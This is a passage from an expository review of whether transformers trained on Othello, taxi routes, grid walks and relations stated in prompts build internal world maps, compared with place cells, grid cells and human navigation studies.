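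*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains how both results can hold. Training can strengthen the representation of a square at a given move in three ways. The representation may help predict the next move (direct learning). The network may attend back to it at later moves and use it for predictions there (pre-caching). Or it may be useful elsewhere in the game and appear at this move too because the network uses the same weights at every move (circuit sharing).

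Rofin and colleagues trained an Othello network twice in exactly the same way, and in the second run they split each weight update into these three parts. They then added up how far each part moved the representation of a square towards its final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, in arbitrary units.

| Source of learning | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that don't |
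|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning has no clear benefit for squares that don't matter for the next move, but the network still learns them through the other two routes. It therefore represents nearly the whole board, though it represents these squares less well than the ones that matter. Rofin and colleagues found that the gap in probe scores between the two groups grows in deeper layers.

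The results depend heavily on the training games. Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 140,000 games between human players. Its top prediction was illegal 5% of the time, and nonlinear probes got at least 9% of squares wrong. Cao and colleagues describe earlier tests of such networks. The same tests also found faults in the street maps of transformers trained on Manhattan taxi rides. Networks trained on championship games accepted a move after one sequence and rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the testers replaced a small share of the networks' moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games became invalid. Expert games cover a narrow range of positions, and a network can predict their moves fairly well without reliably representing the board.

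### Several games in one network

The hippocampal formation reuses its grid lattice from room to room. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) came close to testing whether a transformer likewise reuses its board representation under different rules. They trained networks on a mixture of ordinary Othello and one variant, with 20 million games of each. In the NoMidFlip variant, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour. In the DelFlank variant, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move next to any disc of their own. The same sequence of moves can therefore produce different boards under different rules.

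The mixed networks largely shared one board representation across games. Chawla and colleagues used the probe directions for ordinary Othello to edit the board in a variant, and the edits worked nearly as well as those made with the variant's own directions. This held even for DelFlank, where the two sets of directions had a similarity of only about 0.67.

Chawla and colleagues made another variant, Iago, by keeping the rules of Othello but scrambling the tokens, so that the token for one square stood for another. The probe directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, but the best possible rotation of one set onto the other raised the similarity to 0.98. In 512 dimensions, rotation can bring even randomly shuffled directions to 0.68, so a test on new games is more convincing evidence. They fitted one rotation for all layers, gave the network an ordinary Othello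 game and rotated its activations partway through the network. It then predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly, except when they applied the rotation at the last layer.

A network that uses the same board representation for both games still has to track which rules apply. Many openings are legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip, and for these the network determines which rules to apply mainly around layers 4 and 5. When all the moves so far were legal in both games, Othello moves received 48% of the probability that the network assigned to next moves legal in only one game. Adjusting the components responsible for this choice raised that share to 68% in one direction and lowered it to 1% in the other.

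The results differed for DelFlank because random DelFlank games almost never remain legal under ordinary rules for more than about a dozen moves. A longer sequence that is legal under both sets of rules is therefore almost certainly ordinary Othello. In such games, the network represents the Othello board from early on and largely stops representing the DelFlank board. Probes recover the Othello board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%.

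The networks use one board structure for more than one game, much as a rat uses one grid lattice for more than one room. But the lattice appears within minutes in a room the rat has never seen, while these networks were trained on millions of games under each set of rules. Nobody has shown that a network trained on Othello can apply its board to a new variant after a handful of games. The rotation between Othello and Iago is only superficially like the turning of the grid when a rat changes rooms, because the grid turns in physical space and the rotation mixes 512 abstract dimensions.

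### Rereading the game or updating a position

Both Othello-GPT and a rat in the dark have to work out a hidden state from a series of actions. The rat can use path integration. Othello has an equivalent, in which the new board $B_t$ depends only on the old board and the latest move $m_t$:

$$B_t = U(B_{t-1}, m_t),$$

where $U$ is the rule for updating the board. Othello-GPT can't apply $U$ once per move, since it has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves. Instead, attention gives each position access to every earlier move, and the network largely works out the board afresh each time. Some attention heads look only at the current player's own past moves and others only at the opponent's, which fits the mine-and-yours code. The network does carry something forward, since later positions can use partial results from earlier ones, and it also has a separate feature for the discs that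 the latest move flipped.

Path integration needs very little memory but accumulates errors. A transformer keeps the whole list of moves, so a mistake about the board at move 20 doesn't necessarily carry over to move 21. But it has to do the whole calculation in a fixed number of layers, however long the game is.

The order of moves in Othello affects which discs flip, whereas movements across a floor add up to the same position in any order. Othello-GPT also has no position of its own on the board. It tracks the contents of 64 squares, which is closer to remembering where objects are in a room than to what a grid cell does.

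### Results on the four tests

There is excellent evidence that these transformers represent the contents of each square, but weaker evidence that they represent how the squares relate to one another. When Li and colleagues plotted the probe directions for the 64 squares, neighbouring squares tended to lie near each other in a rough grid. An untrained network produced a jumbled version of the same grid, so some of that pattern comes from the moves themselves. The transformers' representations also distort the relations between whole boards, because they make boards with the same legal moves more alike than they should be.

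The evidence that a network uses its internal representation is stronger for Othello-GPT than for any other network covered so far. Editing single squares in its represented board changes the predicted moves as the rules require, even when the resulting board could not occur in a real game. The network also uses information other than the board. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because most empty squares are legal moves on a crowded board. Edits to the board still worked at that stage, with an average of 0.11 errors.

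The network also passes the inference test, because it finds the legal moves in games it has never seen and on boards that can't occur in a real game. This depends on broad training, since the networks trained on championship games do much worse. MetaOthello shows a network partly passing the reuse test, with rules and tokens it has been trained on at length.

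## Street maps in transformers trained on routes

Unlike an Othello board, which changes with every move, a city's street map stays fixed while the traveller's position changes. A network that generates routes therefore needs both a map and a way to track the current position on it after each turn. A failure of either can produce the same wrong turns. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan and concluded from the transformers' mistakes that they had not learned its street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the best of these networks and found an accurate map. They argue that the network makes mistakes because it fails to track its position on the map.

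### The case against a map

Vafa and colleagues started with the pick-up and drop-off points of taxi rides and a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The ride records don't include the drivers' routes, so the researchers generated three sets of routes: the shortest path for each ride, shortest paths after adding random delays to the streets to imitate traffic, and random walks. Each training sequence names the origin and destination, then lists each move as one of eight compass directions. It doesn't name the intersections along the way or give their locations.

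All three networks predicted a legal turn almost every time, and 96 to 99% of the complete routes they generated for new pairs of origin and destination were valid. But legal next moves are weak evidence that a network has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

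They therefore tested longer continuations. If $m(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gives to move $a$ after route $s$, the continuations it accepts are

$$L(s) = \{a_1 \dots a_k : m(a_j \mid s\,a_1 \dots a_{j-1}) > 0.01 \text{ for every } j\}.$$

Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should have the same $L$. The compression score is the share of such pairs for which the network accepts all 30 continuations sampled after one route when they follow the other. For pairs of routes that end in different places, the distinction score is the share of continuations legal after only one route that the network accepts after that route and rejects after the other. The table also shows how many routes were valid when random legal moves replaced some of the network's own.

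| | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with delays | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Detours at 1% of moves | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Detours at 50% of moves | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Detours at 75% of moves | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

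Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network, adding a false street only where a route didn't fit the real ones. Some of the false streets were labelled north-west but ran east, and others passed over other streets. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate as the network's, was much closer to the real one. MIT's news article *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) reported that the model gave near-perfect directions without an accurate internal map. That describes the two shortest-path networks well, but the random-walk network coped with detours forced at half of its moves.

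### Inside the random-walk network

Beckmann and colleagues call the random-walk network TaxiGPT. It has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. For each intersection $v$, they averaged the activations from all the moments when a route was there, giving $c_v$, and subtracted the overall average $\bar c$:

$$u_v = c_v - \bar c .$$

To identify the current intersection on new routes, Beckmann and colleagues chose the one whose average activation was closest to the current activation. At layer 18, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. A linear probe also predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections from these averages with an $R^2$ of 0.988. An untrained network scored about 0.5, so some of this layout comes from the routes rather than from training. Beckmann and colleagues did not show that the network uses the layout.

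The researchers showed that the network uses the intersection directions by editing its activations. Suppose a taxi at intersection X must go north to reach its goal, while a taxi at intersection T must go east. When a route reached X, they subtracted $1.5\,u_X$ from the activation at layer 11 and added $1.5\,u_T$. In 200 such cases, the network output the move that leads from T to the goal 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% with the directions of random intersections. In a larger test, the edit worked in more than half of the cases for 94% of intersections.

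Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the network stores individual streets. They added the direction representing an intersection to an otherwise averaged prompt, supplied a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets. In a second test, they trained a linear probe for each kind of move to predict the next intersection. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training data. This second result is weaker evidence because a probe could learn a general shift of one block north, whereas in the first test the network itself computes the next intersection.

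TaxiGPT carries forward a running estimate of its position, whereas Othello-GPT largely works out the board afresh at each move. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, removing position information from the activations for earlier moves cut the accuracy of reading the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping position information for the last six moves brought accuracy back to 91.7%. Removing information about the earlier moves themselves left accuracy at 99.0%. TaxiGPT's method resembles path integration, except that it follows streets instead of adding up displacements.

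The network also represents the direction of the goal. Beckmann and colleagues sorted activations into 16 groups by the compass bearing $\theta_b$ of the goal. From each group's average $\mu_b$, they built two axes:

$$v_{\cos} = \sum_b \cos(\theta_b)\,\mu_b, \qquad v_{\sin} = \sum_b \sin(\theta_b)\,\mu_b .$$

An activation's angle in this plane gave the bearing with a median error of 18 degrees. Setting the angle by hand made the taxi follow the chosen direction over 12 moves, again with a median error of 18 degrees. With the plane removed, the share of trips that reached goals 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. Over 99% of moves were still legal, so the network can stay on the streets even when it isn't heading toward its goal.

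### How a good map produces bad routes

TaxiGPT has 4,516 intersection directions, and 90% of their variance lies in 244 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to one another. On average, each direction is 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour. This overlapping storage is known as superposition.

Suppose the activation contains the true intersection's direction with strength $w$. A wrong intersection whose direction lies at an angle $\theta$ then gets a score of $w\cos\theta + n$, where $n$ is the noise along its direction. It beats the true one when

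$$n > w\,(1 - \cos\theta).$$

At 48 degrees, $\cos\theta$ is 0.67. Noise of about 119 is then enough to make the wrong intersection win at a strength of 360, which is typical of mild errors, while noise of 56 is enough at a strength of 171, which is typical of the worst errors.

TaxiGPT uses similar directions to represent intersections with the same legal moves, which Beckmann and colleagues call "affordance packing". They sorted intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves, and 91% had directions closer to their own group's average than to any other's. Most mild errors therefore still produce a legal turn, because the network confuses intersections that have the same exits. The earlier positions then help it find its place again. In a sample of difficult rides, it recovered from 68% of its errors within five moves. When the signal is weaker, the network can confuse intersections that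 share few or no exits, and it then often makes an illegal move.

In TaxiGPT, grouping situations by their legal next moves limits the damage from errors, although the same kind of grouping looked like a defect in the 2025 inductive-bias tests on Othello.

The position signal weakens most in situations that were rare in training. The trips used to draw the map had goals a median of 32 moves away, compared with 9 in ordinary training rides. In some states, the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. These made up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the difficult ones, but 57% of the exits from the street network happened in them. Repeated detours led to similar states.

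This probably also explains why the reconstructed map looked worse than one drawn from routes with random errors. A random error changes one label, and the rest of the route still follows from the true position. After TaxiGPT stops tracking its position correctly, its later moves may follow the streets around another intersection, so the drawing program has to add a nonexistent street that leads there.

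The compression score is also a strict test, because each pair of routes must pass 2,400 checks (30 continuations of 80 moves each). If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of failing, only 9% of pairs would pass. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs, of which 94 failed. In all 94 failures, the activations after both routes still identified the correct intersection. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the goal further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The score therefore mostly reflects how reliably the network finishes a long trip.

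Beckmann and colleagues tested whether TaxiGPT makes mistakes because it loses its place by adding the correct intersection's direction after every move. The share of routes that stayed on the streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. This prevented about two-thirds of the illegal routes but only a quarter of the detour failures. Losing its place therefore causes some of TaxiGPT's mistakes, but many remain unexplained.

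The disagreement is partly about definitions. Vafa and colleagues say a network has recovered the map only if it accepts exactly the legal routes, and TaxiGPT doesn't. Beckmann and colleagues ask whether its internal states mirror the streets and whether it uses those states, two conditions from Shea's work on structural representation. By that definition, TaxiGPT has a map, although some of its routes would still end in the wrong place.

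### Training on shortest paths

The internal evidence supports the conclusion of Vafa and colleagues about the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy in the shortest-path network, and 17.1% in the random-delay network. Probes found the correct next intersection 23.5% and 12.2% of the time, respectively. Both networks did have a usable goal compass. The random-delay network was the same size as TaxiGPT and processed more training tokens (8.4 billion against 4.7 billion), so the kind of route matters more here than the amount of data.

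The shortest-path network also shows that directions that decode position accurately may not work well for changing it. A trained probe read the taxi's position correctly 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the averaged directions. But using the probe's directions to move the taxi worked in only 20.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% for the averaged directions.

Better training on the same random walks reduces the errors. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller networks on these walks for six passes instead of one. With detours at 75% of moves, 85% of routes were valid. Training the network to also predict its own next final-layer activation raised this to 95% and increased compression from 0.65 to 0.71. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports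 that predicting several tokens at once improves compression on shortest paths too.

### A new grid in every sequence

TaxiGPT's map is stored in its weights. It learned the map from 91 million walks through one city, and the map would not help in another city. This kind of memorising may often produce a geometric layout. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) found such a layout in networks that had only memorised the links of small graphs, and traced it to the graphs' eigenvectors.

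In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) studied networks that had to build a new map for each sequence. They trained 12-layer GPT-2 models on four-by-four grids and gave the 16 locations new two-letter names every time. The first model, called the foraging model, learned to predict each step of a 120-step random walk. The second read a walk that visited every location once, then had to give the shortest path between two of them. The third began as a copy of the second and was trained further with random walks of 10 to 50 steps as input.

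The foraging model's accuracy was 100% after two or three steps of a walk, helped by a tendency to reverse the last move. It fell to 71% at around 11 steps, then rose above 96% after 30, as the bias towards reversing disappeared. The model also predicted 98.3% of steps correctly on five-by-five grids.

A linear probe recovered a location's coordinates from its activation at layer 8 with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and the directions for the two coordinates were almost perpendicular. In the last two layers, the activations instead clustered by the moves available at each location, much as in TaxiGPT.

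To find the layer at which the model stops depending on the list of moves, Baumgartner and colleagues set the activations of all the earlier direction words to zero at the input to one layer. The model then had to complete a loop. In the simplest loop, a square, the input gives north, west, south and east, and the model must name the starting location. For loops of 4 to 12 moves, accuracy was near zero when they removed the directions in early layers, but jumped to 100% from layer 8 on, because by then the model had transferred the information it needed to other tokens. The shortest-path models improved only gradually across the layers.

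The second model was perfect on its own task but failed completely with walks of any other length. On five-by-five grids, it solved 3.6% of trips from one edge to the opposite edge. The third model solved 78% of these trips, although it still depended on the direction words.

Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that exploration leads to a map and goal-directed training to a method tied to the path. But the foraging model also learned from every step of its walks, while the shortest-path models learned only from the answers, and this difference could explain the result instead. Training a model on both the steps of the walk and the shortest path would separate the two explanations. The removal experiment also doesn't show that the foraging model uses the coordinates the probe found, because Baumgartner and colleagues didn't edit those coordinates to move the model to another location.

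### Finding the way in animals

An animal can also have a map but mistake its own position on it. In *Distinct neural mechanisms for heading retrieval and context recognition in the hippocampus*, Gagliardi, Normandin and colleagues (2024) disoriented mice and released them in rectangular chambers with food buried in one corner. On the first day, the mice dug about as often in the diagonally opposite corner, which has the same arrangement of long and short walls, as in the correct one. Their place cells aligned with the chamber in one of two orientations, 180 degrees apart, and the orientation predicted where the mice dug. Unlike these mice, which confused places with the same geometry, TaxiGPT tends to confuse places with the same exits.

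*Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (Robinson, Descamps and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest animal version of the teleportation edit. Mice ran along a virtual track and licked for sugar water in one zone. When the experimenters used light to activate place cells for that zone before the mice reached it, the mice licked more where they were. When the experimenters instead activated cells for the start of the track while the mice were halfway along it, the mice ran past the reward zone more often than in the sessions with reward-zone cells. About 14 of the targeted cells responded in a typical session. Cells for the reward zone may also signal an expected reward, but that wouldn't easily explain why the mice ran past it. The experiment is direct evidence that place cells guide behaviour, although the stimulation only biased what the mice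 did and was far less reliable than the edits to TaxiGPT.

Rats also have something like a goal compass. *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation* (Ormond and O'Keefe, 2022) reports that each place cell's preferred directions converge on a point. These points clustered around the goal and shifted when the experimenters moved it. The same cells therefore encode both place and direction, whereas TaxiGPT has a separate plane for the bearing. Distance also has a neural counterpart. *The Hippocampus and Entorhinal Cortex Encode the Path and Euclidean Distances* (Howard, Javadi and colleagues, 2014) reports signals for both path and straight-line distance in people navigating London's Soho.

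The evidence from animals on exploration and goal-directed training is indirect. Tolman's rats explored without reward and later took shortcuts, so a map doesn't require practice at reaching a goal. *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* notes that place fields often cluster at goals when animals repeat the same routes, but studies that require animals to keep planning new routes have not found this clustering. Repeated routes may therefore distort an animal's map, but this evidence doesn't suggest that they prevent one from forming.

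Animals also form maps far faster than TaxiGPT did, for example when grid cells map a new room. *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity* describes inducing place fields by stimulating single neurons at one spot over 20 runs. The foraging model is a better comparison for this speed, because it learns the general structure of grids in its weights and the names in a particular grid from one sequence.

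### Street maps and grids on the four tests

TaxiGPT passes the layout test for connections, since its activations reflect which intersection each street leads to. They reflect distances less clearly, because its directions group more by legal moves than by location. The teleportation edit and the goal compass are strong evidence that the model uses its representation of the streets.

As for inference, TaxiGPT can combine known streets into new routes and usually handles detours, as Tolman's rats did when experimenters blocked a path. Both abilities require only a graph of how the streets connect. Its training walks covered each street more than 400,000 times on average, and none of these experiments withheld a street to test whether the network could infer where it led. No one has tested whether TaxiGPT can reuse what it learned in a second city.

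The foraging model has a clear layout and does better than TaxiGPT on inference and reuse, though the evidence that it uses its layout is weaker. It completes loops among locations whose names it has never seen, which is the same problem as predicting the cat after four moves, and it can do so again with new names or on a larger grid. *MapFormer* (2025) approaches inference and reuse more directly, with a transformer designed to update its position from its moves.

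## Family trees and orderings stated in a prompt

TaxiGPT needed 91 million walks to learn one city, but a general language model can use relations it has just read in its prompt. If the prompt states that Alice has a daughter Beth and that Beth has a daughter Carol, the model can answer that Alice is Carol's grandmother. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, found that the model represents these relations more like a graph of links than a set of coordinates.

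The study tested 11 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, ranging from about 600 million to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt stated two relations among three people or things and then asked about a relation that followed from them. The 14 settings included family trees, orderings (such as height, age or compass direction), genes that activate or repress one another, and equality between variables. The prompts contained no worked examples, and the models had no extra training for the task.

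Models with more than about ten billion parameters answered reliably in most settings. They did about as well when random three-letter strings replaced ordinary names, so they weren't relying on associations with particular names.

### Splicing two prompts

Qin and colleagues used what they call mosaic experiments to find out how the models store the relations. They recorded a model's activations for two prompts, combined parts of both, and held the result fixed while the model processed a question.

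Suppose the main prompt is about Alice, Beth and Carol, and the other reads "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona". The researchers replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve" in every layer. If the model stores a relation by tagging a name with a fact, the tag "has mother Daisy" should move with Eve. If it stores a role in the family separately from the name that fills it, Eve should take over Beth's role, and her mother should be Alice.

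Gemma-3-27B answered that Eve's mother was Alice and that Eve's daughter was Carol, although the second sentence still linked Carol to Beth. If the model had stored only the order of the words, it would have had "Alice has daughter Eve; Beth has daughter Carol", with nothing to connect Eve to Carol. The two sentences must therefore share one role for the middle person. When asked who Alice's daughter was, the model split its probability between Beth and Eve, as expected if both names are attached to that role.

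Qin and colleagues also swapped the position signals of the first two names, which hardly changed the answers. This rules out absolute position in the prompt as the basis of the roles. But every prompt introduced its three entities in the same order, so a role could be little more than a label for "second person mentioned", which would have passed the same tests. Stating the relations in a different order would show whether the roles reflect the family structure.

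### Roles that add to names

The next experiment tested whether the activation $a$ for a name $n$ in a role $s$ is simply a sum:

$$a(n,s) \approx \phi_{\text{name}}(n) + \phi_{\text{role}}(s).$$

If so, subtracting Daisy's activation as the first person in a prompt from her activation as the last person cancels her name and leaves only the difference between the roles:

$$\delta = a(\text{Daisy},\text{last}) - a(\text{Daisy},\text{first}) \approx \phi_{\text{role}}(\text{last}) - \phi_{\text{role}}(\text{first}).$$

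Adding $\delta$ to Alice's activation and subtracting it from Carol's should swap their roles, and the models answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped. A sum can link a name to a role here because each name has its own token. If the model added all three names and all three roles into a single vector, that vector would not show which name went with which role.

The swap worked less well in some of the orderings. Qin and colleagues suspect that the words after each name hold copies of the same information, which the swap left unchanged.

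### Links or positions

A model could combine relations as it reads them, giving each new person a position relative to everyone already mentioned. This would resemble path integration. Or it could store each stated relation as a link and chain the links when a question requires it.

To test whether models chain links or store positions, Qin and colleagues used a second prompt, "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", which differed from the original only in its first relation. Carol is Alice's granddaughter in the original prompt but her sister in this one. They copied the second prompt's activations, from the second relation phrase through "Carol", into the model's run on the original prompt. Those words state only that Carol is Beth's daughter, so a model that chains links should still answer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. A model that stores positions should instead place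 Carol in Alice's generation. Across models and settings, the answers generally matched the prediction for chaining links.

The clearest exceptions came from family trees. When the researchers copied in the opposite direction, from the granddaughter prompt into the sister prompt, some of Gemma-3-27B's answers treated Carol as Alice's granddaughter. Its answers about whether Beth is Carol's mother were also wrong, although both prompts state that she is. Positions would explain this if they count generations. Beth is one generation above Alice in the sister prompt and the copied Carol is two below, so Carol is three generations below Beth and can't be her daughter. But the answer to another question about the same mosaic matched what the links predict. Llama-3.1-70B also had an exception in the original direction of copying.

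Both kinds of information may therefore be present. In Llama-3.1-70B, the activations at the second relation word depended on both relations, while those at the final name depended mainly on the latest relation. Qin and colleagues don't know what determines which kind a model uses.

The test is also less informative for orderings. If Alice is taller than Beth and Beth is shorter than Carol, Alice could be taller or shorter than Carol, but the models don't reliably answer "Unknown" in such cases. This makes it hard to tell what a model that stored positions would have answered.

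### A false memory that works in one direction

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model that separates names from roles has to find Beth's role, follow the link to her mother's role, and retrieve the name attached to it. Attention matches keys and returns values, so the model should need names in the keys first, when it looks up Beth's role, and in the values later, when it retrieves her mother's name.

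Qin and colleagues tested this by replacing selected keys and values with their averages over prompts with different names, which removes information about the particular names. The models still answered correctly when only the keys in the earlier layers and the values in the later layers kept that information, but failed with the reverse arrangement. In Gemma-3-27B, performance fell little when only about 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total, kept the name information.

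They then replaced the remaining values at "Alice" with the values from "Daisy" in another prompt. The model now answered that Beth's mother was Daisy, but still answered that Alice's daughter was Beth. No family tree fits both answers. This happens because the model retrieves Alice's name as the last step in answering the question about Beth's mother, but starts from that name and retrieves Beth's when answering the question about Alice's daughter.

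The one-way effect depends on the form of the question. For yes-or-no questions, the model relied mostly on keys (143 keys and 16 values remained after pruning), and editing Alice's keys changed the answers in both directions. The small set is sufficient but not necessary, since at some stages of pruning the discarded keys and values could also support correct answers. These backup copies may explain why the edits didn't work as expected in some orderings.

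### Lattices from random walks

Other experiments do find a geometric layout. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, assigned 16 unrelated words to a four-by-four grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk over it, written as a list of words. They averaged each word's activations over its recent appearances. With enough context, these averages formed the grid when plotted on their first two principal components.

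What the model had learned in training sometimes remained alongside the new layout. When the researchers arranged the days of the week around a ring in scrambled order, the ordinary ring of weekdays stayed in the first two components, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth.

To measure how well the activations fit a graph, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2,$$

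where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions improved sharply, and Park and colleagues suggest that the model in effect minimises it to work out the structure. They prove that minimising the energy, without letting all the points collapse into one, makes the principal components match the smoothest patterns on the graph. On a ring, these are the same sine and cosine waves that put the months in a circle.

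The ICLR blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. Some attention heads copy information from the previous token. Others, called induction heads, find earlier appearances of the current word and look up what came next. If "bird" followed "apple" before, the model can predict "bird" after "apple" again, which is always a legal step in a random walk.

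Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40 but left the grid visible. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut accuracy to about 0.30 and broke up the grid. Switching off random heads made little difference.

The previous word in a walk is always a neighbour, so copying it mixes each word's activation with those of its neighbours. The blog post shows that one round of such mixing turns random vectors $e_i$ into a grid:

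$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \sum_j T_{ij}\, e_j .$$

Here $T$ contains the step probabilities of the random walk, so the mixing amounts to the first two terms of the successor representation without the discount. The mixing strengthens smooth patterns and weakens jagged ones. On a ring of ten words, it multiplies a wave with $n$ cycles by $1+\cos(36^\circ n)$, which is 1.81 for one cycle, 0.69 for three and 0 for five. The smoothest waves therefore become the leading principal components without any search for a layout. The mixing doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour, because the previous-token heads are active from the start, while the grid becomes clear only late in the walk.

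Park and colleagues have some evidence that the model uses the layout. They moved the current word's first two components to another word's position. The top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the edit. But the components also help identify the word, so the edit may simply have made the induction heads look up a different word.

A better test is whether the model can use the grid in another task. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a walk, followed by examples of a rule such as "move two places down", and asked them to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, the models got about 40% right. Some scored above 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so difficulty with the rule doesn't fully explain the failures.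 Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, did better on lines of words, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

This study and the mosaic experiments both tested Gemma-3-27B. In the mosaic experiments, the model formed a clear internal grid but could hardly use it, while in this study it used its representation of family links well. The tasks differ in size and in how directly the prompt states the relations, but the comparison shows that a tidy plot of a representation reveals little about how well the model can use it.

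Geometry also appears when a network learns a graph slowly, in its weights. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* found this with small graphs, including a four-by-four grid. The task didn't require a layout, since the same networks could memorise the links as separate associations when the researchers froze their input and output vectors. Practising a graph thousands of times may thus produce a geometry that two sentences in a prompt do not.

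### Graphs in human navigation

People's knowledge of space often looks like a graph too. In 2017 Warren and colleagues had people explore a virtual hedge maze with two invisible "wormholes", which moved them to another part of the maze and rotated them by 90 degrees. No flat map can fit this maze. According to *Metric information in cognitive maps*, only one of fifty participants noticed anything odd. The participants learned the routes as well as people in a normal maze did, and the wormholes strongly biased the shortcuts they took. Warren and colleagues concluded that people store a graph of places and paths.

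This graph seems to include distances. Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, found that people who had freely explored a maze mostly reached targets by routes they had never taken. They usually chose the shortest route by distance, even when another route had the same number of links. *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* notes that a graph with lengths and angles can become so accurate that pointing tasks can't distinguish it from a map.

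Experiments with impossible spaces don't always suggest that people represent space as a graph. In *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments*, McAvan and McNamara (2026) had people walk through two virtual rooms that overlapped by a metre. They concluded that people had formed an incorrect but geometrically possible map rather than a graph that could accommodate the overlap.

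In *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs*, Peer, Brunec and colleagues argue that people have both cognitive maps and cognitive graphs. This fits the brain signals for both path and straight-line distance in people navigating Soho. Peer and colleagues suggest that people may learn separate routes first and later fit them into a common frame, or learn a map first and later store the important routes. In the first case, the routes would resemble links read in a prompt and the common frame would resemble geometry learned over long training, though the language-model results come from different networks and tasks.

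### Which kind of map the models build

Qin and colleagues' models come closest to a cognitive graph without distances. They mostly used links between items for both family trees and heights, and the best evidence that they represented positions came from family trees. Peer and colleagues suggest that graphs suit separate links between items, while maps suit continuous dimensions, so one would have expected links for family trees and positions along a line for heights.

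Whether this counts as a cognitive map depends on the definition. It meets the three requirements that Behrens and colleagues derive from flexible behaviour, at least in these small problems. Shea's stricter standard excludes a mere list of links. The mosaic experiments show that models combine links when asked, but not how the models follow those links, so the experiments don't settle whether the models have more than such a list.

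The models preserve which person is linked to which, though a chain of three people is a very small test of layout. The evidence that the models use these links is excellent, because moving a role or editing a name changes the answers as the account predicts. The models also infer relations that the prompt doesn't state, even among made-up names, but they are probably applying familiar rules to new people, since family relations and height comparisons are common in training text. The lattices from random walks have a richer layout, but the evidence that models use them or draw inferences from them is much weaker.

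The family trees stand out because a role difference measured with one set of names works on another, much as the grid lattice is reused in a new room. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a model of the hippocampal formation, also separates structure from content in this way. But each mosaic combined prompts from the same setting, and nobody has tested whether a role taken from a family tree would work in a ranking by height.

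## Attention as key-value memory and the hippocampal index

A language model answering "Who is Beth's mother?" uses keys to find the right role in the family and values to retrieve the name attached to it. Some neuroscientists think the brain has a similar division, in which the hippocampus finds a memory and the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, holds its content. Attention also has the same formula as one step of recall in a model of associative memory, the ability to recall a whole from a part.

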